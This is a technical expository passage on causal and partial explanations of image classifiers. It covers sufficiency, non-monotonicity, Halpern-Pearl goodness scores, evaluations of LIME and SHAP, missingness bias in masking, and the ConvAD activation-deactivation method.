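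The same thing happens with other networks and other tools. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) show a photograph that a vision transformer labels "loggerhead sea turtle". The features that LIME selected were enough to keep that label, but adding three more changed it to "coral reef". In their experiments, each picture was divided into 196 square patches, and an explanation consisted of the highest-scoring quarter. That is far more than a minimal set usually contains, so non-monotonicity also affects explanations that are not minimal, and enlarging an explanation does not reliably prevent it.

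Jin and colleagues use two measures of this weakness. An explanation is "hard stable" with radius r if restoring any r or fewer additional features leaves the label unchanged. The stability rate is the share of those additions that keep the label. They show two explanations of one photograph, from LIME and from a tool called SHAP, that overlap heavily and look alike but have very different stability rates, so visual inspection is not a reliable test. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), an earlier paper on stability, notes that enforcing it requires the classifier to behave almost monotonically, which is especially hard to achieve with neural networks.

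Non-monotonicity also means that the pixels that are enough for a label need not overlap with the pixels that the label depends on. Kelly and Chockler prove that they must overlap if the sufficient set keeps the label however much of the rest of the image is visible. Suppose that such a set had no pixel in common with a necessary explanation. Masking only the necessary explanation would leave the sufficient set fully visible, so the label would stay. But masking a necessary explanation changes the label by definition, which is a contradiction.

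A set tested only on a blank background has no such guarantee. In the three-part picture, P is a sufficient explanation, and R is a necessary one because masking R leaves a score of −2. P and R do not overlap, so someone who saw only P would not know that the label also depends on R.

### One background out of many

A set can pass one test of sufficiency and fail another, depending on what the test puts in place of the other pixels. Kelly and Chockler distinguish three versions:

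- **One masked background.** (M, u₀) ⊨ [V = 1](O = 1). The set V restores the label when every other pixel has its masking value.
- **All partial maskings.** (M, u_W) ⊨ [V = 1](O = 1) for every set of pixels W, where u_W is the context in which only the pixels in W are visible. V keeps the label however many of the other original pixels we restore.
- **A set of backgrounds.** (M, u) ⊨ [V = 1](O = 1) for every context u in a chosen set K. The backgrounds can be different colours or even other photographs, with V pasted on top.

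The ladybug pixels pass on one masked background but not on all partial maskings. AB fails at a different point:

| Test of AB | Values of C, D and E | Range of scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One masked background | all 0 | 9 | passes |
| All partial maskings | each 0 or +1 | 9 to 15 | passes |
| A set of backgrounds | each −1 or +1 | 3 to 15 | fails |

Bassan and colleagues draw a similar line between "baseline", "robust" and "probabilistic" sufficient reasons. A baseline reason preserves the classifier's output for one fixed set of replacement values, a robust reason does so for all replacement values in a given range, and a probabilistic reason does so with high enough probability when the values are random.

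A plain masked background is also an unusually easy test. A classifier has to label even a solid block of colour, but Chanchal and colleagues found that the scores for such backgrounds are almost equal across classes, so a small set of pixels can easily put its own class on top. Photographs of other objects already have a clear top class, and an explanation has to do more "work", in their phrase, to overturn it. A search for the smallest set on a plain background will therefore tend to find one that can put its class on top only on that kind of background.

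### Every multi-context explanation contains a single-context one

A multi-context explanation is a minimal set that is sufficient in every context in K. If K includes the fully masked context u₀, every such explanation contains a single-context explanation, meaning a minimal set that restores the label on the masked background.

Let V₁ be a multi-context explanation. It restores the label in every context in K, including u₀. If no strict subset of V₁ restores the label in u₀, then V₁ is itself a single-context explanation. Otherwise, we can move to a strict subset that does and repeat the check. The set shrinks at each step, so the process ends at a set V₂ ⊆ V₁ that restores the label in u₀ and has no strict subset that does. V₂ is therefore a single-context explanation.

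Lemma 4.2 in Kelly and Chockler's paper gives the inclusion the other way round, as V₁ ⊆ V₂, which appears to be a slip. V₁ restores the label in u₀ and V₂ is minimal, so if V₁ were contained in V₂, the two would have to be equal. The lemma as printed would therefore mean that every multi-context explanation is also a single-context explanation.

The five-feature classifier is a counterexample. Let K contain the fully masked input and every combination of +1 and −1. A set is sufficient throughout K only if its weights total at least 8 more than the weights of the features it leaves out. The minimal sets that meet this condition are ABC and ABDE, which both score 9 in the worst case. ABC contains the single-context explanations AB and AC, and ABDE contains AB and ADE, but none of the five single-context explanations contains either set.

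Sufficiency is a stricter condition when there are many contexts. Fewer small sets satisfy it, so the explanations can only stay the same size or grow. The printed proof mistakenly treats minimality as the stricter condition and concludes that the explanations must be smaller. This error does not affect the result about overlapping explanations, because the proof of that result does not use the inclusion.

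Some single-context explanations, such as BCD and BCE, are not part of any multi-context one. Neither includes A, and no set without A is sufficient throughout K. Adding A to BCD produces a set that works in every context, but D is then unnecessary. Someone who adds features to a brittle explanation until it works in every context may therefore have to remove some of the original ones.

An algorithm may test far fewer maskings than its definition of an explanation covers. Kelly and Chockler describe their algorithm as approximating explanations over all partial maskings, but at each step it runs the network on only two images. One shows the chosen pixels on a masked background, and the other masks those pixels and leaves the rest visible. The algorithm does not test other partial maskings, including any like the one that changed the label from ladybug to newt.

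Chockler and colleagues used a single context because they find the resulting explanations more intuitive. As evidence, they cite the image results from Anchors, an earlier tool that looks for features sufficient to produce the classifier's output whatever the rest of the input contains.

### When minimality does no harm

A thin margin matters only if something outside the set can lower the score. For example, a program might check whether a social network contains ten people who all know one another (a clique of size ten). Any such group is a minimal explanation of a "yes", and it has no margin, since removing one person leaves only nine. But it is completely robust, because these ten still know one another however many people are added to the network.

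*On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) uses cliques to illustrate a general theorem that explanations of a class can hold whatever else the input contains if every other class is "monotone". A class is monotone if removing parts of an input never takes it out of the class. For example, a network with no large clique still has none after people leave it. Suppose part of an input belongs to one class on its own, and a larger input containing that part belongs to a different class. If that other class is monotone, the part must belong to both classes, which is impossible. Most image classes are not monotone. A photograph labelled "newt" may contain a handful of pixels that ResNet50 labels "ladybug" when the rest are masked.

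Minimality is also harmless if K includes every context that matters. Kelly and Chockler prove that when K includes all possible contexts, a multi-context explanation is the same as an abductive explanation. ABC is minimal in this sense, and no combination of +1 and −1 can break it. Its margin is still thin, though. If D could be −2, ABC would score only 7 with E at −1, and the class would flip. Minimality leaves a thin margin over the contexts in K, so the choice of K determines where an explanation will start to fail.

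Finally, some conclusions need only one context. A single successful test shows that a network can label the grey fox "hyena" without its tail, but it does not show that the tail plays no part in how the network classifies the whole photograph. Kelly and colleagues guarantee a set's sufficiency only against the background they used, and they do not claim that the set contains all the information relevant to the network.

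### A brittle explanation of a robust classifier

A classifier can have fragile explanations without being fragile itself. Changing C to −1 breaks the explanation AB when D and E are masked. The same change to the whole input lowers the score from 15 to 9, but the class stays the same because D and E make up for it.

The contrast gets sharper as the evidence becomes more redundant. Suppose a classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 10, and every feature of the input is +1. Any ten features form a minimal explanation with a margin of 0, so a single outside feature at −1 breaks it. But the classification of the whole input changes only after 46 features switch to −1. The classifier is robust because it has so much spare evidence, and a minimal explanation leaves out nearly all of it.

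An explanation may also fail a test because the classifier is working properly. If we paste a few ladybug pixels onto a photograph of a dog, the right label is still "dog". If the network switched to "ladybug", the explanation would pass the test on that background, but an attacker could fool the network the same way. A low success rate on photographs of other objects therefore partly measures how well the network resists small distractions.

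The ladybug case is more worrying because all the added pixels came from the ladybug photograph itself. It shows that ResNet50's labels can change abruptly when most of a picture is blank. Finding out whether they also change abruptly on complete photographs would require making small changes to such photographs and running the network on them.

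## What is a partial explanation, and how is its quality measured?

A partial explanation meets the conditions for an explanation in some contexts, and its quality is the share of contexts in which it does. In the five-feature classifier, for example, keeping A and B at +1 gives the class "positive" for some values of C, D and E but not for others. An all-or-nothing definition would put AB in the same category as a set of features that never works. The idea of partial explanation predates its use on neural networks, and the original example is about a suntan.

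### Victoria's tan

In *Causes and Explanations* (2005), Halpern and Pearl borrow a case from Gärdenfors. Someone wonders why Victoria is tanned. She may have gone on holiday to the Canary Islands, it may have been sunny there, and she may have visited a tanning salon. Most people would accept "she went to the Canaries" as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl's definition rules it out because of one possibility, that the Canaries were cloudy and Victoria got her tan at the salon. The full explanation is that she went to the Canaries and it was sunny there.

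The holiday is still almost an explanation of Victoria's tan. Suppose the probability that it was sunny, given that she went to the Canaries and is tanned, is 0.9. Then the holiday caused the tan with probability 0.9, so it is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

Under the 2005 definition, X = x is an explanation of φ relative to a set of contexts K if:

- **EX1.** φ is true in every context in K. The person asking already knows that Victoria is tanned.
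- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x is true, X = x contains an actual cause of φ.
- **EX3.** No strict subset of X satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so the person asking considers it possible but does not yet know it.

This version has no clause about sufficiency. Halpern and Pearl use the term "sufficient cause" in EX2, but they mean a set that contains an actual cause and possibly some irrelevant elements.

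The goodness of a partial explanation X = x is Pr(K_X | X = x), where K_X is the set of contexts left after removing from K every context where X = x is true but does not contain an actual cause of φ. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, write this as the total probability of the contexts in K where X = x is true and contains an actual cause of φ, divided by the total probability of all contexts in K where X = x is true. They also define an "α-partial explanation" as a partial explanation whose goodness is at least α.

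Some partial explanations cannot become full ones. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that has sound but no picture. The owner knows that a faulty picture tube would explain this, and also that the picture sometimes disappears for no known reason. If there is a 0.1 probability that the unknown cause is at work even when the tube is faulty, the faulty tube is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9. The owner cannot complete this explanation by adding a fact, because the model has no variable for the unknown cause. Naming the cause and adding it to the model would create an explanation where there was none. Halpern and Pearl remark that people have introduced gods for this purpose, and that medicine names clusters of symptoms so that the names can serve as explanations.

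### Probability and explanatory power

Halpern and Pearl distinguish goodness from two other quantities, probability and explanatory power. The *probability* of an explanation is the chance that it is true, given what the person asking knows. Its *explanatory power* depends on how likely the explanation made the outcome before anyone observed that outcome.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three differ. Suppose that, before anyone saw Victoria's tan, there was a 1/6 chance that she had gone to the Canaries, a 3/4 chance of sun there and a 1/3 chance that she had visited a salon, all independent.

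| Explanation | Probability | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She went to the Canaries | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| She went and it was sunny | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the weather improves both goodness and explanatory power, but it makes the explanation less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl see no obvious way to resolve this tension.

For Gärdenfors, an explanation has more power the more it raises the probability of the outcome. A holiday in the Canaries raises the probability of a tan to 0.83, counting the trips on which it was cloudy and Victoria went to a salon. Halpern and Pearl leave those trips out, because the holiday did not cause the tan, and get 0.75. In general, their figure is Gärdenfors's probability multiplied by the goodness, here 0.83 × 0.9. The difference matters most when two things are correlated but neither causes the other. A falling barometer makes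 rain much more likely, so it has high explanatory power on Gärdenfors's measure. It has none on Halpern and Pearl's, because pushing the needle back up would not stop the rain.

High goodness does not imply high explanatory power. If someone considers it barely possible that a forest fire burned without oxygen, the presence of oxygen is a partial explanation with a goodness close to 1. But it has very little explanatory power, because there was almost certainly oxygen in the forest on all the days when it didn't burn. (Eiter and Lukasiewicz use "explanatory power" as another name for goodness, so the term means different things in the two papers.)

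Someone who wants to explain a classifier's output can already see the pixels, so they know whether the explanation is true. EX4 excludes explanations that are already known, so it would rule out every explanation here. The later definition requires only that X = x and φ are both true in at least one context.

### Two scores, α and β

Under the later definition, which Chockler and Halpern apply to images, a partial explanation can fall short on the causal part or on sufficiency, so its goodness is a pair of numbers. X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) relative to K if:

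- **Causal part.** Among the contexts in K where X = x and φ are both true, the probability that some element of X = x belongs to an actual cause of φ is at least α.
- **Sufficiency.** Among all contexts in K, the probability that φ is true after an intervention sets X to x is at least β.
- **Minimality.** No strict subset of X reaches both α and β.
- **Possibility.** This clause is the same as for a full explanation.

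α is a modified version of the 2005 measure, and β is new. Both are minimums that the set must meet, but the figures for the examples below are the exact probabilities.

The score α covers only contexts where X already has the value x, whereas β also covers those where the intervention has to change X to x. A context covered by both can still satisfy one condition and fail the other, because X = x may be enough for the label even where changing X would make no difference.

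This is why Chockler and Halpern's theorem that the causal part is redundant for full explanations does not extend to partial ones. The proof relies on the explanation being sufficient in an altered picture, but that picture may be one of the contexts where a partial explanation fails. Chockler and Halpern note that the theorem would still hold, with α equal to β, if the same contexts satisfied both conditions.

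### Scoring the five-feature sets

The five-feature classifier gives A to E the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and outputs "positive" if the total is at least 8. Let K contain all 32 combinations of +1 and −1, each equally likely. No feature is masked.

After we set A and B to +1, the score is 9 + 3C + 2D + E. It is at least 8 in all four combinations where C is +1, and in the one combination where C is −1 and D and E are both +1. That is five of the eight combinations, so β is 5/8.

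To find α, we look only at the contexts where A and B are +1 and the class is positive. Changing A to −1 leaves a score of at most 5, since the other four weights add up to 10. A is therefore an actual cause by itself in all these contexts, so α is 1.

| Features kept at +1 | β | α |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/32 | – |
| D | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| A | 5/16 | 1 |
| A, C | 1/2 | 1 |
| A, B | 5/8 | 1 |
| A, B, D | 3/4 | 1 |
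| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |

AB and AC are both minimum explanations on a masked background, but AB works in more contexts. The scores also show how much each added feature helps. Adding D to AB raises β by 1/8, while adding C raises it by 3/8 and makes the set sufficient throughout K.

A set can also score well on β without being sufficient on the masked background. B and C together reach only 7 when everything else is masked, so BC is not sufficient there, but it has the same β, 1/2, as AC, which is sufficient.

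In this example α is of little help in choosing between sets, because every set that contains A or B has an α of 1. D has a lower α because it has no causal role in one of the three positive contexts where it is +1. In that context only E is −1 and the classifier's score is 13. Changing D alone lowers the score to 9, which does not flip the class, while changing A, B or C alone does, so D is not part of any minimal change.

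### Nearly always sufficient, almost never a cause

Chockler and Halpern give an example where β is high and α is close to 0. A picture consists of a first pixel and 2n others, each either 0 or 1. The classifier outputs label 0 if the number of zeros among the 2n others is even, and label 1 if it is odd. The one exception is the picture whose pixels are all 1, including the first, which gets label 1 even though it has no zeros and zero is even.

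The number of zeros among the other pixels is even with probability 0.9, and the first pixel is 0 with probability 1/2. As an explanation of label 0, "the first pixel is 0" has a β of 0.9, because setting that pixel to 0 gives label 0 whenever the number of zeros among the others is even. But the first pixel affects the label only when all the others are 1. In any other picture with label 0, changing one of the other pixels changes the label, while changing the first pixel does not.

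Chockler and Halpern give α as 1/2^(2n−1), which assumes, though they do not say so, that every arrangement with an even number of zeros is equally likely. With ten other pixels, there are 512 such arrangements, so α is about 0.002. If the arrangement with no zeros had 80% of the probability instead, α would be 0.8.

β can also be high merely because the label's base rate is high. If the first pixel is independent of the others, label 0 has a probability of about 0.899 with nothing held fixed, so fixing the first pixel adds less than 0.001. That pixel satisfies the minimality clause only because the empty set falls just short of 0.9. Chockler and Halpern admit that the example is contrived, but a high β is equally uninformative for any label that the classifier gives to nearly every input.

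### Scoring LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods

Mothilal and Tan used the two scores to test popular explanation tools. Their stricter causal clause requires some subset of the explanation to be a cause by itself, which can lower α considerably. In the election where one vote is enough, α for A's vote is 1 under Halpern's clause but 1/4 under theirs if all combinations of votes are equally likely, because A's vote is a cause by itself only when B and C abstain. Chockler and Halpern prove that any set meeting the stricter conditions has at least the same goodness under Halpern's definition, so the stricter α can understate a causal role but not overstate it.

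Mothilal and Tan also take K to be all possible contexts, and their wording allows the variables held fixed in the causal test to take values they never had. Chockler and Halpern think this was an oversight that has little effect, because Mothilal and Tan mostly use the plain but-for test.

A further change to α produced a version that could be computed. This version measures how often the output changes when the chosen feature's value is replaced with others and the rest of the input stays the same. Halpern's α varies the background, whereas this one varies the replacement values on a single background. Feature D in the five-feature classifier has an α of 2/3 under Halpern's definition but 0 under the computed version, because changing D alone in the original input never changes the class.

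In practice they used programs that search for counterfactuals, which are altered inputs with a different output. One was their own implementation of a method by Wachter and colleagues, which looks for the smallest alteration. The other, DiCE, looks for several alterations that differ from one another. They computed two figures for each feature:

- **Necessity** is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the program finds when it may change only that feature.
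- **Sufficiency** is the share it finds when it may change everything, minus the share it finds when that feature must keep its value.

They applied these to the top three features according to LIME and SHAP. (SHAP scores a feature by how much adding it changes the output, averaged over combinations of the other features.) They tested 200 inputs from each of three datasets on income and credit, asking for one to eight counterfactuals per input.

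The top features scored poorly. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. When the programs could change only the 17 features outside the top three, they found nearly all the counterfactuals requested, though being able to change 17 features instead of one is a large advantage. Sufficiency was close to 0 on two of the datasets, because the programs found just as many counterfactuals with the top feature fixed. The exception was LendingClub, where the lender's own grade for each loan dominates the predictions. Changing that grade was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% with DiCE.

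Mothilal and Tan also used these searches to rank features by how often the counterfactuals changed each one. On German-Credit, DiCE changed the same two features most often for 98% of inputs, but LIME ranked those features 13th and 18th. The rankings differed even more for a network that predicts hospital admission from 222 features. LIME ranked chief complaints highest, SHAP ranked demographic details highest, and DiCE ranked triage measurements highest. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, that third feature was the triage nurse's rating of severity.

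These results show that a high rank from LIME or SHAP doesn't mean a feature is necessary or sufficient. The rankings may still be right, because a single feature out of 20 will rarely be sufficient. Even A, the strongest of the five features above, has a β of only 5/16.

The sufficiency figure is also a poor estimate of β. A search program looks for any alteration that changes the output, so it can find a failure that would rarely occur at random. ABD keeps the class in three quarters of contexts, but it scores 0 when the program needs only one counterfactual, because the program can set C and E to −1. Conversely, a feature may look more sufficient than it is when the program is bad at finding counterfactuals. Mothilal and Tan saw this on LendingClub, where the Wachter method struggled to find several different counterfactuals for one input.

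Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, avoid the search by altering feature values directly. They study classifiers that predict whether a site contains oil or gas. To measure sufficiency, they copy a feature's value from a reference case into cases with the other output and count how many switch. This measure is closer to β, but it leaves out the cases that already had the right output.

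### Other ways to grade necessity and sufficiency

Leaving those cases out can be an advantage. Pearl's probability of sufficiency is the probability that introducing the cause would bring about the effect, calculated only over situations where both are absent. His probability of necessity is the probability that the effect would disappear without the cause, calculated over situations where both are present.

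Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define the two terms differently. Let c be a condition on the input, such as "A and B are both +1", and let y be an output. Over a chosen distribution of inputs,

PS(c, y) = P(output is y | c holds), and PN(c, y) = P(c holds | output is y).

They compare these to precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier's performance. PS equals β when the features are independent. PN measures coverage, the share of cases with output y in which c holds. In the five-feature example, ABC has a PS of 1 but a PN of 4/5, because one of the five positive contexts has C at −1. ABDE covers that context, so the two sets together have a PN of 1.

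The measures disagree sharply about the first pixel in Chockler and Halpern's example. With ten other pixels and the assumptions above, "the first pixel is 0" scores as follows as an explanation of label 0:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| β | Pictures that get label 0 once the first pixel is 0 | 0.90 |
| PN | Pictures with label 0 whose first pixel is 0 | 0.50 |
| Pearl's sufficiency | Pictures with label 1 and first pixel 1 that would switch to label 0 | 0.017 |
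| α | Pictures with label 0 and first pixel 0 where that pixel is part of a cause | 0.002 |

Pearl's measure and α both show that the pixel hardly matters, but β and PN do not. PN is equally unhelpful for the barometer, which falls before most rain.

Watson and colleagues built a program, LENS, that finds every minimal condition whose PS reaches a chosen threshold. They compared it with Anchors, which also searches for sufficient conditions, on 100 loan applications with a threshold of 0.9. The conditions Anchors found fell below the threshold for 14% of the applications, while those LENS found always met it. LENS achieves this by checking every subset of features, which is impossible for the pixels of a photograph, so Watson and colleagues suggest first grouping the raw inputs into a few meaningful parts, as they did with the sender, subject and opening sentence of an email.

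Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, define sufficiency and necessity using the average of the model's numerical output. A set of features is ε-sufficient if the average output, with that set fixed and the rest drawn at random, is within ε of the original output. It is ε-necessary if randomising the set brings the average to within ε of the model's average over fully random inputs. They look for a small set that minimises a weighted sum of the two gaps. They call the weight α, which is unrelated to the α of goodness.

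An average can hide failures that β would include. Suppose a classifier's original confidence is 0.6, and fixing some set makes it 1.0 on half the backgrounds and 0.2 on the rest. The average equals the original 0.6, so the set is perfectly sufficient by this measure, although the classifier may predict a different class on the backgrounds where its confidence is 0.2.

Searching for necessity as well as sufficiency revealed image regions that sufficiency alone missed. On brain scans that showed several haemorrhages, Bharti and colleagues found that sufficient sets covered one or two of them but never all, while necessary sets included at least part of each. In photographs of faces, the mouth was sufficient for a network to detect a smile but not necessary, because an image generator that filled in a new mouth to match the rest of the face consistently drew another smile. The necessary set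 also included the dimples and eyes.

Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, return to actual causality, which holds some facts fixed while changing others. Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of 20% of female loan applicants and 90% of male ones, and rejects anyone it hasn't checked. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank probably never checked her credit, so her gender seems the better explanation. Pearl's probability of necessity gives the opposite ranking, with 0.18 for her credit and 0.045 for her gender. Her gender scores low because, if Alice were a man, the bank would probably check her credit and reject her for that instead.

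Freezing the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check solves the problem, because a man who had not failed one would probably have got the loan. Halpern's definition requires only that some set of frozen facts reveals the dependence, but finding one can mean searching an enormous number of sets. Urbaniak and colleagues sample sets at random and average the results, which gives a graded score and ranks Alice's gender above her credit. Given an hour of computing time, exact enumeration failed at 17 variables, while their method still gave the correct cause 85% of the time with 89 variables. Sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal. The method is most useful for systems with intermediate steps like the credit check, which the usual model of an image classifier lacks because its pixels do not affect one another.

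### Who chooses the contexts?

All these scores depend on which contexts are chosen and how probable each one is. In the five-feature example, suppose C, D and E are each +1 with probability p. The β of AB is then p + (1 − p)p², which is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 0.98 when p is 0.9. The probabilities can also change which of two sets scores higher. If B is usually +1 and C is usually −1, AC can easily score higher than AB. A company that wanted its explanations to look reliable could choose a favourable distribution without changing the explanations or the classifier.

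Mothilal and Tan write that the choice of contexts effectively defines the type of explanation method, and Bharti and colleagues say that the reference distribution determines what their explanations look like. Urbaniak and colleagues leave three choices to the user, including how to weight the sets of frozen facts. Chockler and Halpern change the distribution for a label such as "no tumour", which is so common that a single pixel could otherwise score highly.

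Halpern and Pearl intended this dependence. Their probabilities are the beliefs of the person asking why Victoria is tanned, and someone who knows the weather in the Canaries needs a different explanation from someone who doesn't. Their reasoning is less reassuring when a developer chooses the probabilities and a patient or regulator has to rely on the result.

Defenders of partial explanations can reply that a full explanation also depends on a choice of contexts. A minimal explanation on a black background has a β of 1 for a distribution that puts all the probability on that background. Few people would explicitly choose this distribution, since almost no real photograph is mostly black. Replacing "these pixels are sufficient" with "these pixels were sufficient on 62% of the following backgrounds" states the choice openly, so others can dispute it or repeat the test with different backgrounds.

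The reply is weaker against a full explanation that covers many contexts. ABC keeps the class in all 32 combinations of +1 and −1, so its β is 1 whatever probabilities anyone assigns to them. Someone still has to choose K, but not the probabilities within it. AB's β depends on both choices, so people who agree about which contexts are possible can still disagree about it.

That disagreement is limited. If two people's probabilities for every set of contexts differ by at most 0.05, their values of β also differ by at most 0.05. Reporting where an explanation fails, as well as how often, also helps. AB fails when C is −1 and D and E are not both +1, whatever the probabilities are. Nobody can list every failure for a photograph with 50,000 pixels, but a researcher can paste the explanation onto a published set of backgrounds and report the results for each type of background.

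## How well do explanations hold up when tested?

A direct way to test an explanation is to paste it onto other pictures. A researcher keeps the explanation's pixels in place, fills the rest of the image with a new background, runs the network and notes whether it outputs the original label. Chanchal and colleagues did this with 100 backgrounds for each explanation, and called the share of successes its β-robustness:

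β = (backgrounds on which the network outputs the original class) / (all backgrounds tested).

This is the β of a partial explanation when every background has equal weight. The count ignores confidence, so a label that barely ranks first is still a success.

### What 100 backgrounds can establish

If the backgrounds are a random sample from a larger collection, the measured β is an estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(β(1 − β)/n) for n backgrounds. With 100 backgrounds, this is 0.05 when β is 0.5, 0.04 when β is 0.2 and 0.03 when β is 0.9. The set AB in the five-feature classifier has a true β of 0.625, so in 100 random settings of the other features it would usually keep the class 53 to 72 times. A difference of a few percentage points between two explanations could therefore easily be due to chance, though testing both on the same backgrounds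 removes some of the noise.

For 100 successes out of 100, the formula gives an error of zero, which is misleading. An explanation with a true β of 0.97 would pass all 100 tests about 5% of the time. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that β is above 0.97, but not that it is 1. Raising that bound to 0.999 would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Rare failures can also be systematic. If an explanation fails on every picture of a newt, and one background in 1,000 shows a newt, a sample of 100 backgrounds has a 90% chance of containing no newts.

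Averaging β over many explanations gives a more precise estimate for a method as a whole. With 150 photographs, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.04. But if all the explanations are tested on the same 100 backgrounds, adding photographs does not correct for an unrepresentative choice of backgrounds. Even many successes on plain-coloured backgrounds would not show what happens when the backgrounds are photographs.

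### A blank area is not an absence

The search for an explanation has a similar problem because it also depends on what fills the rest of the picture. An image network needs a number at every position, so a researcher can only replace a pixel, not remove it. The mostly blank images that ReX tests are therefore unlike the network's training images (out of distribution). Kelly and colleagues take the network's sensible labels as a sign that it can still classify such images.

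Other experiments suggest that networks often misclassify images when parts are missing. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. Whether they removed the most important patches, the least important or a random selection, ResNet-50 stopped recognising a flatworm and labelled the results "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". Across many photographs with half the patches missing, its labels shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the picture was missing, the new labels mostly had little to do with the original ones.

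Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias, and it can ruin an explanation. They ran LIME with eight masking colours and compared the features it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the rankings from two colours agreed barely more than random rankings would.

The masking value can also determine where a minimal explanation lies. Chanchal and colleagues used four masking values to search for an explanation of why EfficientNet-V2 correctly labels a photograph of an ibex, a kind of wild goat. Each search found a set of pixels that the network labels "ibex", but none of the sets included any part of the animal. The same happened with a photograph of a platypus.

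In these cases, the network may have learned to recognise an ibex from its surroundings, which would be a shortcut. Or the visible pixels and the masking colour may produce the label together, which would make the colour a hidden part of the explanation. A search with only one masking colour can't distinguish between these possibilities, because that colour is present in every run.

More elaborate replacements also have problems. Blurring leaves some of the hidden information in place. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that it may restore what the researcher removed. If a dog's snout is removed, for example, the model may draw another one because that is the most likely content for the gap.

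### Switching off part of the network

Activation-Deactivation, the method that Chanchal and colleagues propose, leaves the picture alone and blocks the hidden region's influence inside the network. Their program for convolutional networks is called ConvAD. Each layer of such a network produces a grid of numbers called activations, and each activation depends on a small window of the layer before it. ConvAD keeps a map of which positions are visible and updates it as the picture passes through the network:

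1. It runs a layer in the usual way.
2. For each activation, it calculates what share of the window was visible.
3. If that share is no higher than a threshold τ, it marks the position as hidden.
4. At set points in the network, it changes the activations at hidden positions to zero, so that they have no effect on later layers.

When nothing is hidden, every activation is kept and the output exactly matches the original network's. Chanchal and colleagues prove this, and note that it does not hold for LayerMask, an earlier program by Balasubramanian and Feizi based on the same idea. An explanation from LayerMask may therefore describe a slightly different network from the one in use.

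ConvAD has three limitations that its developers acknowledge. It needs access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor may not have. It works only on convolutional networks, so it can't yet explain a vision transformer. It is also prone to leakage, because a window at the edge of the visible region covers both hidden and visible pixels, and ConvAD must keep or discard the whole result. If the visible pixels are scattered, nearly every window may contain both kinds.

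Chanchal and colleagues set τ to 0 in their experiments, which seems to be the most permissive setting under their own definition, although they describe it as the strictest. At τ = 0, an activation survives if its window contains even one visible position. Some of ConvAD's explanations may therefore succeed partly because of pixels just outside them.

ConvAD also removes the need to choose a colour by setting activations, not pixels, to zero, but zero is still a value, and using it does not guarantee that the activations resemble those from a normal photograph. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that filling hidden regions with zeros at every layer of ResNet-50 created a bright line of activations along the edge, probably because the sudden change triggered the network's edge detectors. LayerMask avoids this by extending the visible values a short way into the hidden region.

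### The results on plain backgrounds

Chanchal and colleagues tested ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2 and RegNetY-12GF on 150 random images each from ImageNet, ImageNet-v2 and PASCAL VOC. They compared ConvAD with LayerMask and with four masking values (minimum, maximum, average and zero). For each image, they looked for explanations at six confidence thresholds γ, from 0 to 0.9. They did this first with ReX, then with pixel rankings from LIME and Grad-CAM. Finally, they pasted each explanation onto 100 plain colours and 100 images of other classes from the same dataset.

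They report that ConvAD beat the other methods by 30–40% on average robustness. On plain colours it was the best method, or close to it, for every network and dataset. None of the four masking values was consistently the best. For RegNetY, the minimum and maximum gave similar results on the two ImageNet datasets, while zero seemed to be the best choice on PASCAL VOC. There is therefore little basis for choosing a masking value in advance.

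ConvAD's explanations were also larger, which complicates the comparison. A larger set covers more of the new background, so it may survive more often for that reason alone. These are the average sizes of the explanations found with ReX on ImageNet:

| Network | γ | Four masking values | ConvAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 2.9–7.0% | 7.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.9 | 11.0–21.8% | 23.8% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 0 | 9.3–10.3% | 16.3% |
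| EfficientNet-V2 | 0.9 | 17.4–18.5% | 26.7% |
| RegNetY | 0 | 1.8–3.7% | 7.7% |
| RegNetY | 0.9 | 6.3–10.2% | 15.9% |

Chanchal and colleagues write that ConvAD's advantage was especially prominent for RegNetY and EfficientNet-V2. On those two networks, its explanations were much larger than any found by masking. The advantage was smaller on ResNet-50, where the largest explanations found by masking were nearly the same size as ConvAD's. We would expect this pattern if size accounted for part of the gain.

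Size probably doesn't account for all of the difference in robustness. On RegNetY, LayerMask's explanations were almost as large as ConvAD's (15.1% of the image at γ = 0.9), yet Chanchal and colleagues report a large gap in robustness. They also measured how much of each explanation they could delete at random, favouring low-ranked pixels, before the classifier changed its label or its confidence fell below the threshold. ConvAD was in line with the best methods on this test, so its extra pixels are not simply redundant.

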